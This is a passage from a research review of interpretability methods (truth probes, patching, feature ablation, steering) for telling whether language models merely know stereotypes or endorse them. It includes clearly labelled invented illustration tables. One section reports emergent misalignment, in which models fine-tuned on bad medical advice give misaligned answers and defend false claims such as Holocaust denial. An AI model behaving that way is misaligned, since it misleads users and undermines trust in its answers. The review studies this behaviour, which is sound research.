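Here s is the claim's raw score, m_F is the average score for false statements and m_T is the average for true ones. If false statements average −3 and true ones 2, a claim with a raw score of −2 has a z of 0.2, a fifth of the way from the false average to the true one. The rise in z after training measures how far the claim has moved towards the average for true statements.

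They also tested behaviour in two ways. In the challenge test, they put a false claim into the model's earlier reply and then wrote, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judged whether the model's response defended the claim. In the reasoning test, they asked a question whose answer depends on whether the claim is true. For instance, if the model had just said that light travels through an aether, they might ask a question that would have a different answer if there were no aether.

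### Playing a character changes little

Fine-tuning Llama to speak as a character raised the score of falsehoods the character would have believed by only 0.05 on the truth scale, to 0.43, so most of that score was presumably there before the training. Claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended the falsehoods 14.2 per cent of the time, and it defended them even less often when it was prompted instead of fine-tuned.

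Role-play had some effect. With a system prompt, raw truth scores fell for every kind of statement, but at one layer they fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed (0.91) than for those the character would have rejected (1.88). All four methods produced a difference in this direction. The difference was small compared with the distance between truth and falsehood. After fine-tuning, for example, it was about 0.08 at the same layer on a similar calibrated scale.

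Some of the difference may come from having any biographical text in the prompt. On Llama, the gap in raw scores was 0.88 with 32 examples about the right character, 0.67 with examples from other characters' lives, and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts. On Qwen, only the examples about the right character produced a gap.

When challenged, the fine-tuned model also defended some kinds of claims more often than others. If the character accepted a claim that is true today, the model defended it 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent for falsehoods the character believed and 0.5 per cent for those the character rejected. The model often retracted a claim while still speaking as the character, so the retractions weren't just a result of it dropping the role.

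Open Character Training had a larger effect. Llama defended the believed falsehoods 62.3 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, and its truth scores shifted towards the character's beliefs. Qwen changed in the same direction, but less.

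### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues studied models trained on bad medical advice. After the training, Llama gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6 per cent of the time, compared with none before. They then tested false claims in thirteen categories, from Holocaust denial to mistakes about capital cities.

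| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement on the truth scale | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment changes what a model represents as true more than role-play does. The figures support this for ordinary role-play, including a character trained on as many examples as the misaligned models. The comparison with Open Character Training is less certain. The 0.28 covers only the two categories that moved most, whose statements deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, and the average over all thirteen is 0.11. The 0.12 for Open Character Training also seems to be a difference between believed and rejected falsehoods at an earlier layer, rather than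 a simple rise.

The behavioural results for emergent misalignment cover all thirteen categories. The models defended even plain factual errors at high rates, so the challenge test may partly measure stubbornness here. Stubbornness can't be the whole explanation, because the misaligned Llama defended false claims 56 per cent of the time and true ones 35 per cent.

For the fine-tuned characters, the probe and the challenge test agreed somewhat. A character had about a 7 per cent chance of defending a claim one standard deviation below the average truth score, and about a 27 per cent chance of defending a claim one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, but it was positive for fourteen of the fifteen characters. The relation did not appear within the categories for emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that probes and behaviour should be used together, since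 either can mislead on its own.

### Separate directions for belief and truth

The result that bears most directly on stereotypes comes from a second probe, which Sturgeon and colleagues trained to separate the falsehoods a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. It was right 95.2 per cent of the time. They then compared its direction v with the direction w of the truth probe by calculating their cosine:

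cos(w, v) = w·v / (|w| |v|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For the two probes it was −0.003, so their directions were almost unrelated.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular too. Scores along perpendicular directions can also be correlated. If one probe uses only the first activation and the other uses only the second, their directions are perpendicular, but their scores will rise together whenever the two activations do.

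The truth scores are stronger evidence. The truth probe gave the believed falsehoods an average raw score of −1.10 and the rejected ones −0.97, compared with 0.41 for claims that are true today and that the character accepted. Both kinds of falsehood scored well below the truths, and the ones the character would have believed scored no higher than the others. A model can therefore carry information about which claims people believed in an earlier period without representing those claims as true.

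The second probe may have found something other than belief, since discarded scientific theories and invented historical events probably differ in other ways too. Sturgeon and colleagues sometimes describe its direction as one for the topic of an era. The experiment also separates what Darwin believed from what is true, but not what people believe now from what the model accepts, a distinction that matters for stereotypes. Few people today believe in the aether, so a probe that tracked *current* public opinion would also have given both kinds of falsehood low scores.

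### The same design for stereotypes

To fill this gap, a researcher could compare claims about one group that differ in how many people believe them. "Old people are bad with phones" is a popular stereotype. "Old people are bad with kettles" has the same form, but presumably few people believe it. The researcher should also include false claims about ordinary subjects, such as "bats are blind", which many people believe, and "bats are deaf", which hardly anyone believes.

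The numbers in the following table are invented. Each is an average over many claims of the same kind, on a scale where 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for ordinary true ones.

| Kind of claim | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular stereotype ("Old people are bad with phones") | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Unpopular claim about the same group ("Old people are bad with kettles") | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
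| Popular factual mistake ("Bats are blind") | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Unpopular factual mistake ("Bats are deaf") | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

In Model A, the probe scores both claims about old people much like ordinary falsehoods. If it gives a high score to "Most people think that old people are bad with phones", the model probably knows the stereotype without accepting it.

Model B gives the popular stereotype a high score but not the popular mistake about bats. Popularity alone can't explain this difference, so it is the best evidence of acceptance in the table. The model might still be representing a base rate, because older people may really have more trouble with phones than with kettles. A real study should therefore use popular claims that surveys have shown to be false or greatly exaggerated.

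In model C, popular claims score high whether they concern old people or bats. The probe may be tracking popularity, or the model may share the public's mistakes on both subjects. If the model reliably says that bats can see, however the question is worded, the probe is probably tracking popularity.

Model D gives high scores to both claims about old people, whether or not the claim is popular. The model may represent old people as generally incompetent, or the probe may respond to the subject of old age. The researcher could check by testing the same claims about young people, along with flattering claims about old people, such as "Old people are good with kettles".

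A single number can summarize how much more popularity matters for the stereotypes than for the factual mistakes:

excess = (phones − kettles) − (blind − deaf)

The excess is 0.02 for model A, 0.56 for B, 0.03 for C and 0.00 for D. Only B stands out, but the other three differ in important ways, so the researcher should also report all four averages. Suppose there are 40 claims of each kind and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the excess is 0.3 × √(4/40) ≈ 0.09, so B's result would be about six standard errors above zero.

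The tests of behaviour also apply here. The researcher could put the claim about phones into a model's earlier reply, challenge it, and see whether the model defends it more often than the claim about kettles. If it rarely did, that wouldn't mean much, because developers may have trained the model to back away from any remark about a group. The reasoning test would be harder to pass by habit, because it could ask how many telephone operators a cab company needs for its older customers without mentioning the stereotype again.

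As of October 2026, no published study seems to have made this comparison for stereotypes. The closest evidence comes from one of Sturgeon and colleagues' categories for emergent misalignment, which includes the claim that women are inherently worse than men at mathematics and science. False claims in this category rose on the truth scale by 0.25 in one model, 0.13 in another and 0.05 in a third, but they did not compare popular and unpopular claims about the same groups. The list of Victorian beliefs may also include some stereotypes, since the instructions for writing it asked for overturned social assumptions, but the results pool these with beliefs about aether and disease.

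A researcher would also have to measure how popular each claim is. Existing collections of stereotypes don't necessarily provide this. *WarBias* (2026), for example, includes 120 claims about military veterans and people displaced within their own country, but does not estimate how widespread they are.

### Likelihood, context and format

A truth probe may respond to how likely a sentence is, and popular stereotypes appear more often in text than unpopular ones. The bat sentences help check for this, because "Bats are blind" should also be more likely than "Bats are deaf". Training a second probe on likelihood is a more direct check. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) uses examples made for this purpose. Their text states no fact, and their labels depend on whether the next token is likely. If scores from such a probe account for the gap between phones and kettles, the gap isn't evidence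 of acceptance.

Schouten and colleagues measured how a truth probe's score for a statement changed when they put another sentence before it. For probes trained on statements without context, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often changed the score about as much as a relevant sentence did. Training the probes on statements with context reduced the effect of irrelevant context but didn't remove it. The story about the cab could therefore change the score of "old people are bad with phones" just by coming before it. A researcher should test the claim on its own, after the cab story, and after an unrelated story.

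A probe's scores also depend on the format of the text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applied truth probes to models with implanted false beliefs. In chat transcripts, even the original model's scores leaned towards the false claims, which suggests the probes worked less well on chats, the format in which people use these models. The paper also found that a system prompt telling models to scrutinize their beliefs lowered the scores of false claims introduced by prompting more than those introduced by training. A single probe reading in one format is therefore not enough to establish that a model accepts a claim.

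A probe's training statements can leave it unclear what the probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes trained only on cases in which a model follows instructions to answer truthfully. The true answer and the instructed answer are always the same in these cases, so the probe may learn either. The paper recommends including cases in which they differ. Similarly, the training statements for a probe that will be applied to stereotypes should include popular mistakes and unpopular truths, because a probe that tracked public opinion would get them wrong.

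It also recommends reporting scores from one fixed probe used across all conditions beside scores from probes retrained for each condition. Both are useful because a fixed probe might miss what the model represents as true after fine-tuning, while a retrained one might learn a slightly different property. In Llama, the cosine between the truth directions before and after emergent misalignment training was only 0.58, compared with about 0.97 for fine-tuning on a character. After the emergent misalignment training, scores for Holocaust denial and similar claims rose by 0.48 with the fixed probe and 0.29 with the retrained one.

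Researchers can also check that a claim and its negation get opposite scores, as *Social Priors* (2026) does with models trained to accept different descriptions of the world.

### How many old people would have to struggle?

Even a perfect truth probe would have trouble with "old people struggle with phones", because the sentence doesn't specify how many old people it describes. Linguists call such sentences generics. "Ducks lay eggs" seems true although male ducks don't, while "Books are paperbacks" seems false even if most books are. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) collected separate ratings from 84 people of how true 208 generics are and how common the property in each one is. A study of stereotypes should collect both, because how true a stereotype seems may not reflect how common the trait is.

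A high score for a generic could mean that the model accepts that most old people struggle with phones, that they struggle more often than the young, or that enough of them struggle for the sentence to sound right. Someone who knew the exact survey figure might still be unsure whether to call the sentence true.

One solution is to replace the generic with a series of definite claims, from "At least 10 per cent of people over seventy have trouble booking a cab with an app" up to 90 per cent, in steps of 10. The researcher would look for the percentage at which the probe's score falls below 0.5. The surveyed figure in the earlier invented example was 33 per cent, so if the scores stayed above 0.5 until 70 per cent, the model would seem to overestimate how many older people have this trouble. Adding "Most people think that" to the start of each claim would show the model's estimate of how far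 the public exaggerates.

This method only works if the probe can handle percentages, which its training on simple facts doesn't guarantee. The researcher can test it on known quantities first. Water covers about 71 per cent of the Earth's surface, so the score for "Water covers at least *k* per cent of the Earth's surface" should be high at 60 and low at 80. If the probe fails this test, the researcher can't trust its scores for statements about old people and phones.

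## Does the encoded stereotype affect the model's own judgments?

Tumurchuluun and colleagues gave the cab story to Llama-3.1-8B, a small, openly available model, in four languages. When the story was ambiguous, the model named the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch, but in Turkish it answered that one cannot tell. When the story added that the grandson was struggling with the app, the model correctly named the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish, but still named the grandfather in Dutch.

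The model may have given the Dutch answer because a stereotype overrode the story, or because it misread the Dutch sentence. A probe can't show which explanation is right, because a model can encode a stereotype without using it. Researchers can learn more by changing the activations while the model produces its answer.

### Patching and ablation

**Activation patching** compares two runs of the same model. In the clean run, the prompt is the version in which the grandson struggles, and the model answers "the grandson". In the corrupted run, the prompt is the ambiguous version, and the model answers "the grandfather". The researcher saves the activations from the clean run, then repeats the corrupted run, replacing its activations at one layer with the saved ones. The later layers compute from the copied values. If the model now answers "the grandson", something in the copied activations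 changed its answer.

A patch can also have an effect too small to change the answer. The researcher can measure this effect by subtracting the score of the strongest rival answer from the model's score for "the grandson". If this margin is −2 in the corrupted run and −0.5 after the patch, the patch has moved the model 1.5 points towards "the grandson", although the model still answers "the grandfather".

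Each layer needs a separate run, and so does each token if the researcher wants to test them one at a time. A story of 60 tokens in a model with 32 layers would take 1,920 runs. **Attribution patching** estimates all of these effects together:

Attr(l) ≈ ∇m · (a_clean − a_corr)

Here a_clean and a_corr are the activations at layer l in the two runs. The gradient ∇m lists how quickly the margin would change if each activation in the corrupted run increased slightly. If there were only two activations, with a gradient of (0.5, −1) and a difference between the runs of (2, 0.5), the estimate would be 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The method requires only the two runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every layer.

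The estimate assumes that the margin changes at a constant rate from one set of activations to the other. If the effect levels off halfway, the estimate will be too large, and if the effect starts only after the activations pass some threshold, the estimate may miss it entirely. A researcher should therefore confirm important results with a real patch.

**Ablation** removes the part of the activations that links age with phones by setting it to zero or to an average value. The researcher then checks whether the model still names the grandfather.

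### Decodability and influence at different depths

Tumurchuluun and colleagues used a probe and attribution patching on three models of similar size. Their questions came from MBBQ and covered age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

For the probe, the researchers wrote out each disambiguated story and its question twice, once followed by the correct answer and once by the stereotyped answer. They averaged the activations over the whole text at each layer and trained a linear probe to tell the two endings apart. They report the probe's macro-F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.5.

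| Model | Best probe score | Layer where influence on the output first appears | Distance between the two peaks, as a share of the model's depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.845 | 11 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.899 | 17 | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 17 | 36% |

The probes did best in the middle layers, at layer 15 in Llama and layers 21 to 23 in the other two models, but influence on the output was greatest at the final layer in all three. In Llama, the average size of the attributions was 0.394 at the final layer, compared with 0.237 across all layers.

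With shuffled labels, the probe's average score stayed between 0.494 and 0.498, so it was not simply fitting noise. A heavier penalty on large weights lowered the real scores but left the peak in the same place. On OLMo-7B, a model trained mostly on English, the probe's best overall score was only 0.606, with 0.757 in English and an average of 0.556 in the other three languages.

But the probe may not have detected stereotypes, because the stereotyped answer in every pair is also the wrong one. A probe could score well by detecting that the final words contradict the story, even if the model represented nothing about stereotypes. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, because contradicting the story is a real property of the text. The high score at layer 15 might only mean that Llama's activations there encode whether the answer fits the story.

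MBBQ allows a better test. In some of its stories the grandfather struggles, so the stereotyped answer is correct. A researcher could train the probe on stories that go against the stereotype and test it on stories that fit it. The probe should pick out the grandfather if it had learned to detect stereotyped answers, and the grandson if it had learned to detect wrong ones. The versions with ordinary first names would also help, because a probe that separates right from wrong answers there can't be relying on a stereotype about old age.

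The late peak in influence is also less surprising than it may look. The model computes its next token from the last position's vector after the final layer, so whatever distinguishes one answer from another must be in that vector by then. If a researcher copied every token's activations from the clean run at any one layer, the remaining layers would repeat that run exactly, so an exact patch of this kind would show no peak. The rise with depth must therefore depend partly on which tokens the researchers patch and on how accurate the gradient estimate is at each layer.

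The comparison is still useful in practice because it shows that the layer where a probe performs best may not be the best layer to intervene on.

### Removing features one at a time

Tumurchuluun and colleagues then ablated parts of the activations using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of many separate features. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognizable, such as old age or kinship. To ablate a feature, the researchers set it to zero, converted the remaining features back into activations, and let the model continue its run.

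They looked for features that responded differently to the stereotyped answer ("grandfather") and the other answer ("grandson") after the same ambiguous story. They then removed these features one by one and measured the change in bias on SHADES, a different collection of stereotypes, in English, Spanish and Dutch. A negative change means less bias.

| Autoencoders | Model | Features tested | Average change in bias | Tests with a significant reduction | Features with a stable effect across languages |
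|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 535 | −0.055 | 9.6% | 18% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | 499 | +0.0002 | 1.8% | 7% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma-2-9B | 744 | −0.016 | 3.1% | 6% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | 702 | −0.0008 | 4.3% | 6% |

At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 2.5 per cent of tests would show a significant reduction by chance. Only the Llama-Scope result is far above that. Llama-Multi, applied to the same model, had almost no average effect, so the result depends heavily on how the autoencoder divides up the activations.

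Removing features selected for disability raised the measured bias by 0.280 with Llama-Scope but lowered it by 0.090 with Gemma-Scope. No feature had a stable effect across the social categories, so the researchers found nothing like a general feature for prejudice.

Most of the features the researchers could interpret seem to represent groups, not stereotypes about them. Of the 139 Llama-Scope features with descriptions, 123 had one that matched the category the feature was selected for. The age features concerned things like years, seniority and childhood, while the gender features concerned pronouns, words such as "women", and family roles. Removing an age feature therefore tests whether representing old age affects the output, not whether the belief that old people can't use phones affects it.

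The bias score is based on an earlier measure that compares the probabilities a model assigns to more and less stereotyped sentences. A model that knows a stereotype without endorsing it should also assign high probability to the more stereotyped sentences, because people write them. A lower score after an ablation could therefore mean that the model has become worse at predicting what prejudiced people write.

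### When a model misses the group

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that represented a group more clearly produced fewer stereotypes about it. The paper compared the original version of Llama 3 with the version that its developer had trained further to behave as an assistant.

In some prompts, they asked the model to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". In others, they asked how strongly it agreed that "black" was related to "revolver". They adapted the method for these prompts from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), in which Bai and colleagues found biased word associations in models that pass explicit tests of bias.

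In the 70-billion-parameter model, assistant training reduced agreement with the negative associations from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. On the pairing task, however, it raised the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative word from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent, where random pairing would give 50. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colours, the assistant-trained model made the stereotyped pairing in 38.5 per cent of answers, somewhat less often than chance.

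The assistant may have been treating "black" and "white" as colours. To check, Sun and colleagues used a smaller version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They copied its activations for the two words into a new prompt, which asked whether a placeholder referred to race or colour. They then calculated a score from the changes in the probability of each answer:

race-blind score = ΔP(colour) − ΔP(race)

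The assistant's activations scored 0.188 on the pairing task, almost the same as the 0.189 for prompts that explicitly mentioned colour. The score for prompts with names was −0.345. The original model scored close to zero on the pairing task, which means its activations favoured neither meaning.

Next, they replaced the smaller assistant's activations for the two words with activations from the text "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The replacement worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18. Further training on 431 examples in which the words referred to race reduced biased pairings to 42.4 per cent.

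Sun and colleagues suggest that when the model represents race, a response learned in safety training suppresses the association. They did not identify the mechanism, but their interventions are good evidence that representing the words as racial changes the model's answer. In this case, a probe for race would have found a stronger signal where there was less bias.

It is less clear that the original associations were racial stereotypes. If the model processed "black" as a colour, it may have paired the word with "revolver" because many guns are black, and with guilt because English often uses "black" for bad things. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if people could plausibly interpret it as racial. This is a sensible way to assess harm to readers, but not to determine whether a model endorses a claim about Black people.

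Word pairing is also a less direct test of how a model judges a person than the BBQ questions about Black and White people. When the researchers trained only the early layers, biased answers to those questions fell from 46.5 to 26.4 per cent.

### Guessing who the user is

The cab story is about strangers, but the model can also pick up clues about the person it is talking to. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on 2,500 artificial dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and social class. Each dialogue also mentioned someone from a different group, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so that the probes would learn to detect the user's group rather than any group mentioned in the text.

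The researchers then applied these probes to users who gave only a name, a job or a preference. In Magistral, a French model, the gender probe separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989. When users mentioned their occupation, the gender scores followed the real share of women in that job, with rank correlations of 0.785 to 0.866 in the three larger models. These scores could reflect accurate base rates, but they also agreed fairly well with popular associations, so the study can't show which of the two the models had learned.

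Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the probe directions influence what the models write by adding them to the activations during generation. Moving along the race direction shifted a model's guess about the user's parents' country of origin between Nigeria and France. Moving along the gender direction shifted its guess about the user's first name. Both results show that the model can use its representation of the group, but guessing a name from a gender involves no stereotype about what men and women are like.

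The career advice is more relevant to stereotypes. Given a choice between two occupations, OpenAI's GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male one 82.7 per cent of the time when its stored notes on the user mentioned a sport associated with men, and 62.5 per cent when they mentioned one associated with women. It refused more than 98 per cent of requests for advice "as a man" or "as a woman".

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that inferred demographics shape the recommendations. This may be true, but outside researchers can't inspect GPT-5's activations, and the study reports no intervention on career advice in the open models either. A user's sport could also affect the recommendation directly. A model might suggest construction work to a weightlifter because both involve lifting heavy things. The tests with names avoid this problem, since a person's name has little to do with their fitness.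 GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba about twice as often to users with female-sounding names.

### What users say and what models infer

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied the reverse inference, from a user's stereotyped interests to the user's group. Their simulated users asked three small chat models for advice over six rounds of conversation. Some of these users talked about foods or drinks (such as miso soup or beer), hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group.

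After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, a probe on the model Gemma classified the user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral topics. In Llama the figure rose from 0 to 24.6 per cent. But when users asked directly about their race or gender, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of answers. The inference appeared more often in answers to indirect requests. When one such user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

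The inference sometimes conflicted with what the user had said. When a conversation's topics were stereotypically associated with a different gender from the one the user had stated, Llama's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time. Gemma's indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped gender more often for every combination of genders, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

These models treated an interest as evidence of group membership, while the cab story tests whether a model treats group membership as evidence of a trait. The same association could support both inferences, but they don't have to be equally strong. Most knitters may be women even if most women don't knit, so a model that guesses that a knitter is a woman could be right much more often than one that guesses that a woman knits.

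### Judging people by how they write

The best-known evidence that models judge people by group, even when they aren't told the group, comes from research on dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave twelve models texts in African American English and in Standard American English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. Many of the texts were translations of each other, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real".

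When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured adjectives such as "intelligent", "ambitious" and "brilliant". For writers of African American English, its top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models were also more likely to give these writers less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death for murder, which is consistent with the traditional stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could explain the associations, and concluded that neither was enough.

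A small later study found a similar pattern in more recent models. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini on fifteen pairs of sentences, one in African American English and one in standard English. Claude Haiku called the writer lazy for ten of the African American English sentences and three of the standard ones. When forced to choose between software engineer and janitor, it chose janitor for fourteen of the African American English sentences and eight of the standard ones. The other two models showed little or no difference in the choice of job.

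If we ignore the pairing, a gap as large as fourteen to eight would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time. Some pairs also differ in more than dialect. For example, "I am exhausted" becomes "I be tired as hell", which adds a swear word. Ullasci and colleagues describe their results as exploratory.

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, trained probes for two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes: warmth, or how friendly someone's intentions seem, and competence, or how capable they seem of acting on them. Three small models wrote messages from imaginary users with assigned traits, such as "caring" and "unintelligent". The probes identified the traits from the model's activations with about 75 to 90 per cent accuracy. When the researchers asked the models for their impression of the user, the answers matched the assigned traits little better than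 chance, because the models usually gave a positive impression.

The probes scored writers of African American English as less competent, and slightly less warm, than writers of equivalent texts in the English associated with White Americans. But Llama's example of an unintelligent user misspells "know" and "computers". A competence probe trained on such messages may partly detect unusual spelling, which would also lower its scores for writers who use "workin" or "tryna".

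Deas and McKeown also compared the probe scores with the models' replies to 2,000 real messages. A larger model tended to rate the replies as better when the warmth and competence scores were higher. Higher competence scores also went with less hedging, with regression coefficients from −0.69 to −1.18. The expected number of hedging terms at the highest possible competence score is therefore between 31% (e^−1.18) and 50% (e^−0.69) of the number at the lowest.

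The regression controls for the length of the message and the reply, but not for how clear the request is. A muddled question may both lower the competence score and make a good reply harder to write, even if the score doesn't influence the reply. To test whether it does, the researchers would have to change the activations along the competence direction while keeping the message the same.

### The group, the answer and the trait

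These studies provide evidence for three different claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose the seventy-year-old network engineer asks a phone company's assistant for help.

- **The model represents the group.** A probe can tell from the activations that the user is old.
- **The group affects the answer.** The model gives her different instructions from those it would give an otherwise identical user of thirty.
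- **The stereotyped trait carries the effect.** Her instructions are different because the model represents her as bad with technology.

A model could give her different instructions because of her age without using the belief that she can't cope with phones. It might offer larger print, or suggest a phone call because many older customers have asked for one. It might also have learned to be especially polite to older people.

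A researcher can estimate how much of the effect of age depends on the model's representation of the trait. In an invented example, the model gives the beginner's instructions to 20 per cent of thirty-year-old users and 50 per cent of seventy-year-old users who send the same message. The researcher then holds the activations along the "bad with technology" direction at their value for the younger users, while still letting the model represent each user's real age. If the rate for older users falls to 26 per cent, then 24 points of the 30-point difference, or 80 per cent, depended on that direction.

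Most of the evidence so far concerns the first two claims. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti changed representations of gender and race, and most of the features that Tumurchuluun and colleagues could interpret were about groups. Hofmann and colleagues came closer to studying the trait by asking for adjectives, but a model could associate the same dialect with both negative adjectives and worse jobs without using the adjectives to choose the jobs, or the reverse.

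### A test with two outputs

Even if the effect operates through the trait, the model may be using the stereotype only as a fact about what people think. The best way to distinguish this from endorsement is to change the encoded stereotype and measure both the model's report of what people believe and its own judgment of an individual.

The researcher starts with a probe for "old people are bad with phones", trained on contrasting claims so that it doesn't merely detect old age. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is an activation vector, the intervention is

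h′ = h + (t − u·h)u

where t is a target value, such as the average for texts that have nothing to do with the stereotype. This moves the activations to the target along one direction and leaves them unchanged along every direction at right angles to it.

With the intervention in place, the model answers two versions of the question about the ambiguous story: "Who would most people say was not comfortable using the phone?" and "Who was not comfortable using the phone?" The following percentages are invented and show how often a model names the grandfather, or the equivalent character in other stories about the same stereotype.

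| Result | What most people would say | Own judgment | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 90% | 60% | |
| Neither answer changes | 89% | 59% | The model uses this direction for neither answer, or has the same information elsewhere |
| Only the report changes | 45% | 58% | The direction carries stereotype knowledge |
| Only the judgment changes | 88% | 20% | The direction affects the model's own judgment, as endorsement requires |
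| Both change | 45% | 20% | Both answers depend on the direction, for reasons that need further tests |

With 400 stories, a figure of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a one-point change is within sampling error. A fall from 60 to 20 per cent would be far too large to be explained by chance.

If only the report changes, the direction the probe found isn't responsible for the model's judgments, but the model could still endorse the stereotype through some other representation. If neither answer changes, the model may hold several copies of the same information. Tumurchuluun and colleagues acknowledge that their ablations don't account for this kind of redundancy. A researcher could look for further directions that carry the stereotype and remove them together.

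If only the judgment changes, the model might have been relying on a base rate. The researcher should repeat the test on stories in which the grandson struggles, where the base rate no longer matters. If Llama stopped naming the grandfather in the Dutch version after the intervention, and its reading of other Dutch stories stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that the model endorses the stereotype.

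Removing the phone direction could also increase the share of stereotyped judgments. Sun and colleagues made a model produce fewer biased associations by giving it a clearer representation of race. If the phone direction also helps trigger a caution that the model learned in training, the model might name the grandfather more often without it. The direction would then affect the judgment by suppressing the stereotype.

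### When one direction serves two purposes

The result is hardest to interpret when removing the encoded stereotype changes both the model's report of what people think and its own apparent judgment. A model that endorses the stereotype might infer that other people agree with it, much as Bush's supporters tended to think that others liked him too, so removing its belief would also change its report of what people think. A model that only knows the stereotype might treat the ambiguous question as a request to guess what a typical reader would say, in which case removing its knowledge of public opinion would also change its apparent judgment.

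Another possibility is that the intervention removed more than the researcher intended. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, measured this problem for gender. Some occupations have a gender by definition, such as "waitress", while others have only a stereotypical one, such as "plumber". The researchers gave models sentences that began with an occupation and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They then fitted

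log(P(he) / P(she)) = β₁ × stereotype + β₂ × fact + constant

where the two scores say how strongly stereotypes and definitions connect the occupation with men. The exponential of each coefficient gives the factor by which the odds of "he" rise for each extra point.

| Llama 3 8B | Factor for stereotype | Factor for definition |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| After removal with SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
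| After removal with LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| After removal with SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SAL and LEACE are existing methods for removing a property so that no linear probe can detect it. Both removed most of the effect of the stereotype, but they also made the model rely much less on what the words mean. SPLICE, the new method, preserves a second property that the researcher specifies. If P is the matrix that changes the activations, the method requires

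P Σₓz = 0 and P Σₓy = Σₓy

where Σₓz describes how the activations vary with the property to remove and Σₓy how they vary with the property to keep. It worked better here, though not perfectly. In two versions of Llama 2, it made the model rely on definitions more than it had originally.

For the two-output test, a researcher could try to remove the claim about old people while preserving the claim that most people believe it. This is possible only if the two claims vary along different directions. If they share a single direction, the method would have to remove that direction and also leave it unchanged, which is a contradiction. Holstege and colleagues therefore have to assume that the directions don't overlap in this way. Their method also sometimes fails in middle layers, where probes for stereotypes often do best.

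### Checking for side effects

An intervention may change an answer simply by disrupting the model. Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed activations towards the gender or race that a user had stated, which helped the models keep to that identity. With stronger pushes, the answers mentioned the group more often, until they contained only its name. Pushing towards "no information" about the user's group was meant to stop the models from guessing, but it made them mention the stereotyped group more often in their indirect answers.

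Further training can cause similar problems. When Sun and colleagues trained the later layers of their model to represent race, it failed to give a proper answer to 17.4 per cent of questions, up from 0.7 per cent. A drop in stereotyped answers is weaker evidence of reduced bias if the model also answers fewer questions.

For the cab story, the researcher should record how often the model names each man, responds "cannot answer", or gives no usable answer. The judgment has improved if "cannot answer" replaces "the grandfather", but a model that starts naming the grandson at random may only have become confused. Pushing the activations by the same amount in a random direction shows how much disruption any change of that size is likely to cause. Pushing them the opposite way along the stereotype direction should make the model name the grandfather more often. This second check is especially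 useful for a model that already responds "cannot answer" every time, because removing the stereotype couldn't make its answers any less stereotyped.

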